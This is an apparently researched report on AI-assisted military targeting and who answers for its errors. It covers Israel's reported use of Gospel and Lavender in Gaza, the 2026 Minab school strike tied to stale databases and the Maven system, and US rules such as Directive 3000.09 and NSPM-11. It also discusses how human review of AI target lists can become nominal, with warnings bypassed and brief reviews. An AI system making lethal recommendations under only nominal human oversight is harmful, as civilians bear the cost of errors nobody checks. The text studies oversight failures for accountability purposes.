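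American military cases don't fit this idea very well. Central Command cleared the Patriot crew who shot down the Tornado, and the Pentagon punished nobody for the Kabul strike. Neither the operators nor the people above them took the blame. Human approval can therefore protect an institution even if nobody blames the operator, because investigators may call the approval an honest mistake and investigate no further.

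Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses at a congressional hearing on 16 September 2026 warned that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions. The experiments support this warning when reviewers are hurried or can't check the evidence. A signature shows that someone could have stopped the strike, but not that they were likely to notice a reason to stop it. An army could measure how likely reviewers are to notice errors by adding targets it knows to be wrong to the queue, blocking strikes on them, and counting how many the reviewers catch. Airport security services test their staff in a similar way with images of fake weapons. A commander who had seen the results could no longer claim to be unaware of how reliable the approvals were.

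## What happened when AI produced target lists in Gaza?

The Israeli army reportedly knew how often its targeting software was wrong and relied on it anyway. The war in Gaza began after Hamas-led fighters killed around 1,200 people in Israel on 7 October 2023. Most public information about the software comes from anonymous Israeli intelligence officers, and the military disputes much of what they say.

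### Gospel, Lavender and "Where's Daddy?"

Gospel (*Habsora* in Hebrew) proposes buildings to attack. Seven current and former members of Israel's intelligence services described its use in +972 Magazine's November 2023 investigation, *‘A mass assassination factory’*. They said it could generate targets almost automatically, far faster than people had before. The army also kept files on most potential targets, including homes, with an estimate of how many civilians an attack would kill.

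The Israel Defense Forces (IDF, 2024) describe a more modest role for Gospel. They say it combines data from separate sources and suggests buildings for an analyst to investigate. The analyst must then examine the basis for the suggestion, and an intelligence officer must approve the target.

Northeast Herald quotes another military statement that describes "automatic tools to produce targets at a fast pace". The stated goal is a complete match between the machine's recommendation and a person's identification. That is sensible if it means the machine should be as good as an analyst. But if commanders measured success by how often analysts agreed with the machine, analysts had a reason not to disagree.

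Six intelligence officers told the journalist Yuval Abraham that Lavender gave almost every resident of Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad (Abraham (2024), in *‘Lavender’*). Woodcock and Rehak (2026), in the interview *“Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system”*, explain that the software learned from a small set of confirmed fighters and compared everyone else with them. Someone then chose a threshold, and everyone who scored above it became a potential target. Because the score measured resemblance to known fighters, a police officer, a fighter's cousin or the new owner of a fighter's old phone could score highly.

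The IDF calls Lavender a "general-purpose database" that organises existing intelligence, and denies that it is a list of people to attack. This description leaves out the scoring, but in a 2023 lecture an Israeli officer had described a system that compared people with known fighters. "We rank the results and determine the threshold," he said. He also stressed that people make the decisions. Abraham doesn't establish that this system, which the army first used in 2021, was Lavender, but it seems to have worked in the same way.

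A third program, "Where's Daddy?", tracked people on the list and alerted a targeting officer when they entered their family homes. It apparently relied on phone location data. According to *Gaza*, a Human Rights Watch release, phone locations are too inaccurate for military decisions, especially after the damage to Gaza's phone networks. The IDF's explanation covers Gospel and Lavender but not this program.

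### The figures and the denials

| Subject | What officers told Abraham | What the IDF says |
|---|---|---|
| People marked by Lavender | Up to 37,000 | Lavender is not a list of confirmed operatives who may be attacked |
| Errors | About 10 percent of those marked | Staff verify the data, and the tools reduce errors (it gives no rate) |
| Review | About 20 seconds, to check that the target was male | An analyst examines the intelligence, and an authorised officer approves the target |
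| Civilian deaths allowed | Up to 15 or 20 for a junior suspect in the first weeks, and over 100 for some senior commanders | Each strike needs its own assessment, and the rules forbid approval by category |

Some of these figures come from very few people. The 20-second figure comes from one senior officer, whom Abraham calls B., who said he spent that long on each target. But B. trusted the software more than he trusted a soldier who had just lost a friend, so it is harder to dismiss his account as hostile.

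The IDF's account and the officers' can't both be entirely true, even though the IDF mostly describes what its rules require and staff may not follow them. The IDF says an analyst always identifies the target, while the officers say that from about two weeks into the war they could treat Lavender's output almost as an order. Logs from those weeks could probably resolve the disagreement, but the military hasn't published them.

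The 10 percent figure came from intelligence staff, who checked a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had marked and judged that 90 percent were affiliated with Hamas. A sample of that size can estimate the rate to within a few percentage points. But Hamas also ran Gaza's government, and being affiliated with Hamas doesn't make someone a lawful target, so the share of people whom the army had no right to attack may have been higher than 10 percent.

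The error rate would also depend on the threshold. B. said the list reached 37,000 people at its peak, and that when the army defined a Hamas operative more broadly, the software proposed police officers and civil defence workers. Michael Schmitt, a scholar of the law of war, estimates in the Lieber Institute's *The Gospel, Lavender, and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2024) that Hamas's armed wing had 30,000 to 40,000 members and Islamic Jihad a few thousand more. If Lavender was right about 90 percent of the 37,000, it had identified at least three quarters of these fighters. That would be remarkable, so the error rate at the peak was probably higher than in the test.

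### What senior officers accepted in advance

The army said it attacked 15,000 targets in the first 35 days, or about 430 a day. Ben Daniel's opinion essay *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* (2026) links this pace to political pressure. It cites an Israeli newspaper's account of a cabinet meeting two days into the war. When the chief of staff said the army didn't have 5,000 approved targets, Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu reportedly answered, "I don't care about targets."

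B. described similar pressure lower in the ranks, with superiors shouting for more targets. On days when too few people scored highly enough, he said, the army lowered the score required for an attack. If the officers are right, their superiors also decided to rely on the software after a single test, to set a fixed limit on civilian deaths, and to attack suspects at home, where they were easier to find. For junior suspects, they chose unguided bombs to save the more expensive ones.

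The limit on civilian deaths probably did more harm than the error rate. One officer gave the example of a house containing one Hamas member and ten civilians. If the army bombed 100 such houses, killing everyone inside, and ten of the targets were not fighters, the strikes would kill 900 civilians in the houses of real fighters and 110 in the other ten, including the misidentified targets. Flawless software would prevent only those 110 deaths.

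The military told the Washington Post that its tools had, if anything, reduced harm to civilians, according to The Jerusalem Post. Even if the tools reduced the harm from each strike, they could have increased total harm by making many more strikes possible. David Omand, a former head of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, warned in The National (2024) against jumping to conclusions, since nobody independent had examined the systems. He added that if things were going wrong, it was because people had set the wrong rules. This puts the responsibility on senior officers rather than on the software or its reviewers.

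### What reviewers knew and checked

Lavender's reviewers seem to have known a good deal about its errors, unlike the American Patriot crews of 2003, who had learned to trust their system without question. B. knew the 10 percent figure and the most common cause of error, which was a suspect giving his phone to a son, a brother or another man. Yet he only had to check that the target was male, sometimes by listening to a voice. This could catch a wife who was using the phone but not a brother. The officers said that nothing else in the process would detect a civilian man whom Lavender had marked by mistake.

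Telling reviewers the error rate did little good, because they had no time or instructions to look for the errors. One officer said reviewers learned to think that even if they weren't sure about a particular person, "statistically it's fine". It is also unclear whether anyone used known mistakes to improve the software. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* found no indication of a process for correcting the model while it was in use.

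If checking only the target's sex was the approved procedure, commanders could hardly claim ignorance of it. They may have known less about the tracking lists. Another officer told Abraham that one day, "totally of my own accord", he added about 1,200 people to the tracking system because the number of attacks had fallen. An army with effective control measures would have required a superior's approval for that.

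Later steps had weaknesses too. B. said that in the first week officers didn't really count the people in each house because they couldn't tell who was at home. Abraham also reports that the army sometimes bombed a house when the target wasn't there, because nobody had checked in real time.

### What prosecutors would have to prove

A reviewer like B. would be very hard to convict of attacking civilians. He believed that about nine in ten of the people he approved were fighters, so he probably lacked the intent that the ICC requires. He could probably defend that belief even under the ICTY's recklessness standard. Prosecutors would have a better case against a reviewer who heard a small child's voice on the phone and approved the target anyway.

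The officer who added 1,200 names made a more serious choice than a reviewer who followed the procedure, and he later recognised this. He knew the army might kill these people. But to convict him, prosecutors would also have to prove that he meant to expose civilians to attack, rather than people he believed were fighters.

The best evidence of intent against senior officers would be a decision to attack people they knew were police officers or civil defence workers, who are normally civilians. B. said it would be a shame to waste bombs on such people, which suggests someone had noticed who they were. An officer who thought working for Hamas's government made them lawful targets would have made a mistake of law, which is rarely an excuse. But if senior officers lowered the threshold and merely expected more mistakes, they were at most reckless, which is probably not enough at the ICC.

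The limit on civilian deaths could support a charge of disproportionate attack, but the relevant knowledge was split between different people. Whoever set the limit at 20 made a general judgement about what a junior fighter's death was worth, without knowing about any particular house. The officer who approved a strike knew about the house but, on this account, only compared the expected civilian deaths with the limit. Perhaps neither made the personal judgement that the ICC requires. The Rome Statute also lists this crime only for international conflicts. In November 2024, ICC judges found that there was both an international and an internal conflict in Gaza, but applied the rules for internal conflicts to the fighting between Israel and Hamas.

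Cho proposes a presumption of recklessness, using Gaza as the case study. Under that presumption, a commander could cite the test on several hundred people as evidence of care, but prosecutors could cite the same test to show that the commander knew one person in ten was misidentified.

### Schmitt and his critics

Woodcock and Rehak argue that using Lavender leads to systematic violations of the law of armed conflict. Scharf and Bazzy developed their "digital subordinates" proposal with Gaza in mind, and they call human control over such systems an illusion.

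Schmitt sees nothing inherently unlawful in Gospel or Lavender. In his view, they can help analysts find relevant intelligence they would otherwise miss, and an army that failed to use them might sometimes breach its duty to take precautions. He thinks critics have taken the 20 seconds out of context, because checking Lavender's output is only one step in a longer process, and some targets need little time to verify. But he finds it "especially troubling" that analysts may have accepted whatever the systems produced. He says he has no first-hand knowledge of how the IDF uses them.

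Much of this disagreement is about facts. Schmitt relies largely on the military's description, in which an analyst looks up someone already under suspicion, while the critics rely on the officers' description, in which the software supplies the names. If the officers are right, the later steps Schmitt points to would address the critics' concern only if they included a check on whether the target was a fighter. The officers described later checks on the number of civilians, but none on the target's identity.

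Even on the officers' account, it would be difficult to show that Lavender was indiscriminate by nature, because a 10 percent error rate is far below the 50 or 70 percent that Bo discusses. The case for recklessness is stronger, because the army reportedly knew about the errors, dropped the checks that might have caught them and lowered the threshold when targets ran short. Ben Daniel objects to the legal test itself, arguing that it applies to one attack at a time and is therefore almost useless for judging the overall result once software produces thousands of targets.

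### The accountability that followed

The military says the allegations are false. In September 2026, Abraham and Rachel Szor released *NAZA*, a documentary named after the army's Hebrew acronym for collateral damage. It includes a claim that the army approved a strike that risked 500 civilian deaths. The military called this "completely false" (Ynet, *IDF rejects NAZA claim it approved Gaza strike risking 500 civilian deaths*, 2026). It later repeated its denial that AI selected targets (Ben Kimon, *Nearly month after controversy, IDF hits back at ‘NAZA’ film*, 2026).

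The military also objected that the film relied on uncorroborated testimony from junior intelligence staff, as i24NEWS's *'The tragic consequences of war do not justify distorting the facts,'* (2026) reported. The objection has some force because a junior analyst may not know why a general approved a strike, but the analyst is a good witness to how long a review took and what it involved.

By late 2026, nobody appeared to have faced charges or discipline over the use of Gospel or Lavender. In November 2024, the ICC issued arrest warrants for Netanyahu and his former defence minister, Yoav Gallant, mainly for denying food and other essentials to people in Gaza. The judges also found reasonable grounds to believe that the two men, as civilian superiors, had failed to prevent or punish deliberate attacks on civilians, but the evidence supported this finding for only two incidents. The court's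 public summary doesn't mention AI, and Israel rejects the court's jurisdiction.

The army acted much faster after its drones killed seven aid workers from World Central Kitchen, an American food charity, on 1 April 2024. AI is not known to have chosen the target. The drones hit three of the charity's cars one after another, although the charity had coordinated its movements with the military. Four days later, the army announced that its forces had mistaken people in the cars for Hamas gunmen and had broken its operating procedures. It dismissed a colonel, who was the brigade's chief of staff, and a major in charge of fire support. It reprimanded the brigade and division commanders, and it reprimanded Major General Yaron Finkelman, the head of Southern Command, for his overall responsibility.

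The army imposed these penalties without finding that anyone had meant to kill aid workers, and it penalized a general who hadn't ordered the strike. It could discipline officers over Lavender on the same basis. Foreign pressure may explain part of the difference, since six of the seven victims were foreigners and their governments demanded answers. The World Central Kitchen inquiry also found that a rule had been broken. If a reviewer spent 20 seconds on a target because that was the approved procedure, an inquiry into whether he followed procedure would clear him. Investigators would have to examine the procedure itself and the conduct of the senior officers who approved it.

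## Who was responsible for the strike on the school in Minab?

The strike on Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran, took place on 28 February 2026, the first morning of the war. American procedure required more checking than the approved procedure in Gaza, which reportedly required very little, but senior officers reportedly approved the target without the additional checks. Most public information about the decision comes from anonymous officials, because the Pentagon hasn't released its investigation.

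### From naval base to school

The school building used to belong to a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, the force that reports to Iran's supreme leader. Satellite images from 2013 show the building and the base in one compound. By early 2016 a wall separated them and the school had its own entrances, according to satellite analysis in the Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026). The New York Times (2026) found that, over the years, the watchtowers disappeared and the school gained a painted sports field and blue and pink walls. Images from December 2025 show dozens of children playing in the yard. The school also had its own website, according to Stewart and Ali's *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (2026).

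In 2019, an American intelligence analyst noticed that the site seemed to have become a school. The analyst recorded this in a digital tool that had no link to the main database the military uses to develop targets. Analysts reviewed the site several times in later years, but nobody updated the database. These details come from press reports that 25 senators cited in a July letter to the Pentagon (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026).

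That database, called MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on people typing in changes. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. In 2020, Congress's auditors pointed out long-standing problems with the system.

Reports differ on how old the information was. Harici's *Senior US military officers ignored system alerts on obsolete targets* (2026), which summarises a CNN report, says the record for the site was more than ten years old. The Decoder, citing the New York Times, says the imagery was seven years old. An image from 2013 would show a single compound, while one from 2019 would show the wall, the entrances and the play area. If planners had the newer image, the school was already visible in it, so the image's age wasn't the main problem. In that case, either nobody looked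 closely or the military label on the file influenced how planners interpreted the image.

### The approval

The Defense Intelligence Agency gave Central Command a target code that labelled the school building as military. Officers at Central Command used the agency's data to create the coordinates for the strike. It is unclear what they thought the building was. One person told the Washington Post that the records described it as a factory, while another mentioned an arms depot in the same area.

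Both MIDB and MARS displayed warnings that information about the Iranian targets needed updating before use. According to CNN's three sources, senior commanders bypassed the warnings to save time. Analysts had thousands of records to update, so they started with mobile targets and sites that posed an immediate threat to American forces. The base in Minab was a fixed, lower-priority site that they didn't get to before the war began. *知情人士：美袭击伊朗女校因指挥官忽视情报过时警告* (袁, 2026), a report on the CNN story by the Chinese news agency Xinhua, adds that Pentagon leaders kept pressing junior officers for targets.

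Commanders can also ask for target vetting, an optional check on the accuracy of the intelligence. The Decoder reports that a former senior intelligence official called it unthinkable to skip this check on the first day of a campaign, but it is unclear whether Central Command requested it. The public also doesn't know who approved the target. The Washington Post's sources say approval usually comes from a three-star commander, or someone higher if the target is sensitive.

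### The missiles and the dead

The provincial governor said the strike happened at about 10:45 am, roughly an hour after the bombing of Iran began. But a father told the Washington Post that he reached the school at about 11:20, after a call asking parents to collect their children, and was waiting outside when the first missile hit. He lost two sons, aged seven and eight. A media organisation with government ties was present at the interview, but a video that the newspaper verified shows at least four plumes of smoke.

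Another video shows a Tomahawk cruise missile hitting the neighbouring base. The United States is the only country in the war that uses Tomahawks, and Israel says it had no part in the strike. The number of missiles that hit the school is still unknown, according to the Associated Press report *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago* (95.5 WSB, 2026).

Estimates of the death toll range from 157 to 182. Airwars spent months checking names against public sources before publishing its figures, according to Airwars' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike*.

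| Who gives the figure | Children | Adults | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airwars, counting only people it could name | 123 | 34 | 157 |
| Airwars, full range | Not given | Not given | 157 to 168 |
| Iranian officials, in March | Most of the dead | Not given | At least 175 |
| Iranian state media | 168 | 14 | 182 |
| American senators, citing reports | About 120 | Not given | At least 175 |

Airwars has the best-supported figure, because outsiders can check its list of names. The number 168 is both Airwars' highest total and the state media's count of children, so somebody may have mistaken a total for a count of children. Even the lowest figure would make this one of the deadliest American strikes on civilians in decades. The senators' letter says it would be the worst since 1991, when American bombs killed more than 400 people in a shelter in Iraq.

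### Human error or AI?

Early reports mostly blamed human error rather than AI for the strike. Officials told the New York Times in March that new technology was unlikely to have caused the mistake, which was probably a common human error. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, went further and argued that AI would probably not have made this mistake. People had missed changes in the satellite images, and an internet search might have found the school.

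In September, Bloomberg reported that Pentagon investigators had partly blamed the use of AI. According to a summary by China's state broadcaster CCTV, *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), they found that flawed intelligence, old imagery and over-reliance on AI all contributed to the strike. Some Central Command staff had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent information about targets. A Palantir spokesperson said the company is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in the intelligence.

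Although their headlines suggest more disagreement, in both accounts the false information came from records that people maintained, and other people failed to check it. Neither account says that software misidentified the school in imagery as a base. The September account adds that some people didn't check because they thought Maven would.

It is less clear how the building got onto the strike list. The Washington Post reports that Maven suggested targets for the campaign, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance. But a former senior defence official told the newspaper they would be surprised if the site hadn't already been on an older list. Both could be right if Maven took an old entry from the database and presented it to planners with a priority attached. In that case the software would have made an existing error easier to act on. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*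 (O'Connor, 2026) reports a similar account from former officials, who said the systems had largely done what they were programmed to do, while the people using them may have been unable to keep up.

Some targeting experts hope that more AI will prevent such mistakes, for instance by comparing each target with public maps. This could help, but commanders reportedly bypassed the databases' existing warnings that the information was old, and they might well have bypassed another general warning from Maven. A warning that public maps show a school at the target's coordinates would be harder to dismiss, because it would be about that particular building.

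### What each person knew and could have stopped

There is no public evidence that anyone involved meant to hit a school, so their responsibility depends on what they knew, what others had told them and whether they could have stopped the strike.

The analyst who noticed the school in 2019 has the best defence, having recorded the change seven years before the strike. The analyst might deserve some blame if they knew the note would never reach the targeting database and didn't tell anyone who could correct it, but there is no public report of this. The analysts who reviewed the site later have a weaker defence, because each had another chance to correct the entry, though they may have been looking for something else, such as missiles at the base. Those who worked on the records in early 2026 had a better excuse, because they had to update other targets first.

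Each entry in the database has an agency responsible for keeping it up to date. A person familiar with the process told the Washington Post that for this site it was probably either the DIA or Central Command's own intelligence staff. If neither was sure, each could have assumed that the other was checking. The databases carried warnings not to rely on old entries, which counts in the DIA's favour. But the DIA oversees both databases, and its leaders had known about the problems with them since at least 2020.

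The DIA's leaders could also foresee this kind of mistake because there was a famous precedent. In 1999, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people, after the CIA gave the military wrong information based on old maps. The planners had assumed that the CIA had verified the site. The CIA's director, George Tenet, told Congress that database maintenance had suffered because his staff were spread thin. If the DIA's leaders had the money and authority to fix the system, failing to do so was negligent, but it doesn't make them war criminals.

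The operators include the crew who fired the missiles and the Central Command staff who prepared the target. The crew couldn't see the target, so on the known facts they did nothing wrong. The staff are harder to judge. If nobody had told them that Maven doesn't check the age of its data, their trust in it was partly their commanders' fault. But anyone who saw the database warning and ignored it can't use Maven as an excuse. The staff could have objected, but they couldn't put the building on the strike list without a senior officer's approval.

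If CNN's sources are right, the commander or commanders who approved the strike probably bear the most responsibility, because they had a warning and could have removed the target, postponed it or asked for a recent image. Speed is a weak excuse. The staff had ranked the base too low to check before the war, so it is hard to see why anyone had to strike it on the first morning. At 15 minutes per site, ten analysts could have compared 1,000 sites with recent images in about three working days. Properly updating each record would take longer, but a recent image would have shown the playground.

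Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, offered a partial defence in May when he testified that the school was on an active cruise missile base. His testimony might explain why planners wanted to hit the area early, but not why they aimed at the school, and it is hard to reconcile with reports that the base had a low priority. A school also doesn't become a lawful target by being next to a base.

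The commander would still be hard to convict of a war crime. The warnings were about the age of the information and didn't identify the building as a school. A commander who waived them for hundreds of targets at once may never have looked at this entry. That commander would have known that some targets were probably wrong, but not which ones, and the ICC probably wouldn't treat this as intent. The case would be stronger under the ICTY's recklessness standard, because the risk was easy to reduce. The commander could cite the DIA's label as a reason to believe the building was military, but users had been warned not to rely on information that old.

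CNN's sources may have their own reasons for blaming commanders. If they work in intelligence, for example, this would move the blame away from their agencies. A separate American official told CNN that the failures went back years and involved many layers of possible mistakes, which spreads the blame beyond the commanders. Both accounts could be accurate, since years of bad record-keeping created the error and the approving officer could have caught it.

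Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut the staff responsible for protecting civilians. They helped commanders plan attacks and check that targets were military. Michigan Public (2026) reports that he cut these teams by 90 percent. The team at Central Command shrank from ten people to one full-time employee before the war. Zhang (2026), in *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI*, reported in July that the Pentagon was using AI in their place.

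Nobody can show that a full team would have saved the school. Ten people couldn't have examined thousands of targets in a few weeks, though they might have added the school to a no-strike list years earlier. Even if the staff cuts didn't cause this mistake, Hegseth is responsible for making such mistakes more likely, because he could foresee that fewer people would check targets. If he was also among the Pentagon leaders who demanded targets faster, he increased the work while reducing the staff who could catch mistakes. Deciding to employ fewer advisers isn't a crime, so holding him accountable for the cuts is mainly a matter for Congress and voters.

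Palantir's statement is reasonable about the data, since the company doesn't maintain the military's records of Iranian bases. It is less convincing about flaws in the intelligence, because Palantir designs what users see. If Maven showed an old entry without the warning that the database attached to it, the design helped to mislead users. Public reports don't show whether this happened. If Palantir's training materials explained that Maven doesn't look for outdated records, commanders should have passed this on. But Palantir shares the blame if it knew that users thought Maven checked for them and didn't correct that belief.

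### What has happened since

Within a week of the strike, the first two stages of the US military's standard damage assessment indicated that American forces had hit the school. Cohen reports in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence* that the third stage, in which the DIA normally reviews all the intelligence about a strike, had not begun by early July. An official told CNN that a separate investigation, led by a general from outside Central Command, was meant to replace it, but one of CNN's sources said the military could have done both at once.

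The same source said military leaders feared embarrassment. In 2025 a Defense Intelligence Agency review had contradicted President Trump's claims about the damage to Iran's nuclear sites, and the agency's director later lost his job. The general submitted the findings in April, but Central Command held on to them and let only a few officers see what the witnesses had said. American officers were still choosing targets in Iran and could have learned from the mistake if they had seen the findings.

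Cooper said in May that the investigation was "coming to an end", according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026). The Pentagon still called it ongoing in July. Trump first blamed Iran, although Iran has no Tomahawk missiles. In June he said, "I don't think it was us." In July he accepted that old intelligence or an American mistake might have led to the strike, but doubted that any report could be conclusive.

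Democrats in Congress have pushed for answers. In March more than 120 of them wrote to Hegseth, asking how the military had used AI and whether the Pentagon would investigate the strike as a possible war crime. Common Dreams reports that Adam Smith, the senior Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee, told Cooper at a hearing in May that the United States used to acknowledge such mistakes quickly. The 25 senators who wrote in July asked for a briefing and gave the Pentagon a week to hand over the complete investigation, a public version and a plan to prevent another such strike.

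The Pentagon still hadn't published the report in September, and the United States had not publicly accepted responsibility. Neither appeared to have changed by early December 2026, more than nine months after the strike. There was no public sign that anyone had been disciplined, and the American public didn't know which officer had approved the target. The Israeli army, by comparison, disciplined officers within days of the World Central Kitchen strike.

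## What do governments now require of commanders and operators?

The officer who approved the Minab strike worked under American rules that cover weapons in detail but barely address software that proposes targets. In 2026 the White House, the Pentagon and Congress set out to change those rules, while diplomats negotiated over autonomous weapons in Geneva. Most of the resulting texts direct armed forces to keep human judgement in the targeting process, but few specify how much is enough, and the main American text sets no penalty for using too little.

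### Directive 3000.09

The U.S. Department of Defense first issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons, in 2012 and reissued it in January 2023. It requires designers to build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the ...". The directive doesn't define "appropriate". This requirement applies to a weapon's design, so a weapon can meet it even if the operator approves every target without looking. A separate rule requires anyone who authorises, directs or operates these weapons to use appropriate care and follow the law of war.

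The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons sets out how to get approval for them. It doesn't require a human operator in the loop, and these weapons by definition don't need one. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 version at the Pentagon, said at the time that it doesn't prohibit the development of any particular weapon, according to Breaking Defense. A Pentagon official quoted in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* nevertheless said that, under the directive, a human operator has always been in the loop.

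The directive is more specific about testing. The services must test weapons in realistic conditions against an adaptive enemy and look for unexpected behaviour. A weapon must complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask an operator. Reviewers must also consider the risk to people and objects that aren't targets, which matters because the loitering munition in the earlier example could stay within its time and area limits and still hit a bulldozer.

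That review is the directive's strongest safeguard. Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before the services field it. In the second review they check that training is adequate, that operators can understand the controls, and that lawyers have examined the weapon. If the services later substantially change the weapon's software, targets or operating environment, it needs a new review.

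Semi-autonomous weapons don't need this review, nor do supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles against sudden attacks by targeting equipment rather than people. The exemption for supervised systems probably covers missile defences like Patriot, even though Patriot's automatic mode contributed to the loss of a friendly aircraft in 2003. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review for urgent military need. DefenseScoop (2023) reported that Pentagon officials repeatedly declined to name the weapons that had gone through the review, so outsiders can't easily judge how strict it is.

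Most of these duties fall on designers, testers and officials. The instructions for the senior officers who run operations are shorter. These officers must use a weapon in ways consistent with its design, testing and certification, and with its operators' training. An officer who took a weapon tested only at sea and used it in a city would probably break this rule, regardless of intent.

### Why targeting software mostly falls outside it

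*The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) explains that the line between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons depends on who judges the target. A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to engage only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific group, but a model of tank does not. A munition that could attack only six tanks counted by a drone would probably be semi-autonomous, while one that may attack any tank inside a box on a map is autonomous.

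Maven seems to be neither, because the directive excludes systems that aren't weapons. The definition of a semi-autonomous weapon does mention showing potential targets to operators and ranking selected ones, but as functions of a weapon system, and Maven passes targets to people who choose among many aircraft and launchers. The case for inclusion would be stronger for software built into one particular launcher.

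The Minab strike shows that this leaves out mistakes about what a target is. If the missiles flew to the coordinates that people had given them, they worked as designed. The directive aims to prevent "unintended engagements", which it defines as the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators didn't intend to target, including unacceptable collateral damage. On a literal reading, the strike on the school might not qualify, because officers apparently did intend to hit that building.

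Software outside the directive is still subject to the Pentagon's AI principles and to a 2021 memo with six tenets on matters such as oversight, testing and monitoring. NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a survey by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. The office surveyed ten officials working on ten AI weapons and tools, including some that identify targets. Four said their requirements weren't aligned with the tenets, and three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment.

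Ten projects out of more than 300 is a small sample, and some were at an early stage. The staffing figures are harder to dismiss. The office that helps to teach these guidelines had ten authorised posts, but only three were filled in February 2026. The Pentagon agreed with the GAO that it should fix the understaffing, but had not done so by late October. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, pointed out a more basic limit: "It's a memo, right, at the end of the day".

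### The White House memorandum

President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on 5 June. It gave the Pentagon until 3 September to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered a review every year. No updated version appeared to be public by early December, so the 2023 text remains the best guide to what American officers must do, and nobody outside government can say what an update would change.

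The memorandum requires AI systems to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and its results and take corrective action. This is a weaker standard than approval of each attack, because someone could meet it by correcting the software after a wrong strike. The memorandum does more for awareness, giving officials 120 days to create a curriculum that teaches personnel to use AI within the rules and understand its limitations.

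The memorandum's passage on accountability also offers little on strikes. Commanders remain responsible for meeting its obligations, but these concern free speech, ideological bias, surveillance and privacy. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that the memorandum places accountability for AI within the military chain of command rather than with outside regulators. A commander would then answer to superiors who may have demanded more targets, which was also the weakness of Kraska's "command accountability".

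The memorandum also weakens an outside check, the limits that companies place on the use of their AI. Agencies must ensure that no company can disable an AI system that troops depend on, or materially modify it without approval. They must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy, although they can grant temporary exceptions. Defence Secretary Hegseth had already ordered in January that vendors accept "any lawful use" of their models, according to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026). Without the companies' limits, civilians depend more heavily on the government's own rules, though it is reasonable to want elected officials rather than a software company to decide how an army fights.

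Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat from Arizona, worried that a rushed update would weaken those rules. In a letter to Hegseth, Gallego (2026) asked how the Pentagon would reduce the risks if it shortened testing or limited the ability of commanders and operators to exercise judgement. Horowitz told NOTUS that he was less concerned, because he trusts the military to want reliable weapons. He is probably right about that, but a reliable missile can still destroy the wrong building if an officer selects it as the target.

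### The new targeting doctrine

The Pentagon approved a new joint targeting doctrine in April 2026. Bloomberg reported on 25 June that it provides for AI that initiates actions while people monitor it. The Russian news site Life.ru (2026) summarized Bloomberg's report under a headline claiming that the Pentagon would entrust AI with choosing targets, which goes further than Bloomberg's description. Bloomberg's description is itself a news summary, and what the doctrine permits depends on its exact wording.

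Software could "initiate" an action by pointing a satellite at a road or by opening a target file. People would still have to approve any strike, even if the software chose the target badly. But if the software could start the attack itself, the person monitoring it would only be on the loop. Unlike software that only pointed satellites, a weapon that worked this way would be autonomous under Directive 3000.09 and would normally need senior review.

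If operators monitored strikes instead of approving them, investigators would ask why the operator didn't stop the strike and whether there was time to notice that anything was wrong. American commanders must follow joint doctrine unless they judge that exceptional circumstances require something else. Departing from doctrine isn't automatically an offence, but an inquiry could use the doctrine to decide what a careful officer would have done.

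### The defence bill

Congress could turn some of these policies into law through the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual bill that sets defence policy. The Senate Armed Services Committee's version, finished in June, would require the Pentagon to "ensure personnel exercise appropriate levels of human judgment". Requiring people to exercise judgement is stronger than the directive's requirement that weapons make it possible.

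The committee also wants systems that let commanders and operators exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". This phrase is harder to interpret. It could mean that people must keep the power to stop an attack, which designers can provide. It could also mean that someone must answer for a wrongful death, which no design can guarantee because it depends on what superiors and courts do afterwards.

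The detailed provisions may matter more. As Liang describes them, systems would have to let humans supervise and intervene, include a fail-safe for manual control, and record the data and logic behind target selection. The Pentagon would also have to collect reports of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. If Maven had kept such target-selection records before the Minab strike, investigators could check whether it displayed the old entry without the database's warning.

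The bill would probably cover software like Maven, since NOTUS reports that it would forbid the military from using AI to plan attacks without appropriate human judgement. But NOTUS notes that the bill doesn't explain what that judgement would look like, so an officer who spends 20 seconds on each target could claim to have exercised it. The bill also relies on the Pentagon's operational testing office to check that systems work in realistic conditions, but the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two thirds.

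A separate provision would have the Pentagon study how AI affects essential military skills. Human review depends on those skills, because an analyst who is out of practice at reading imagery can't check software's analysis of it.

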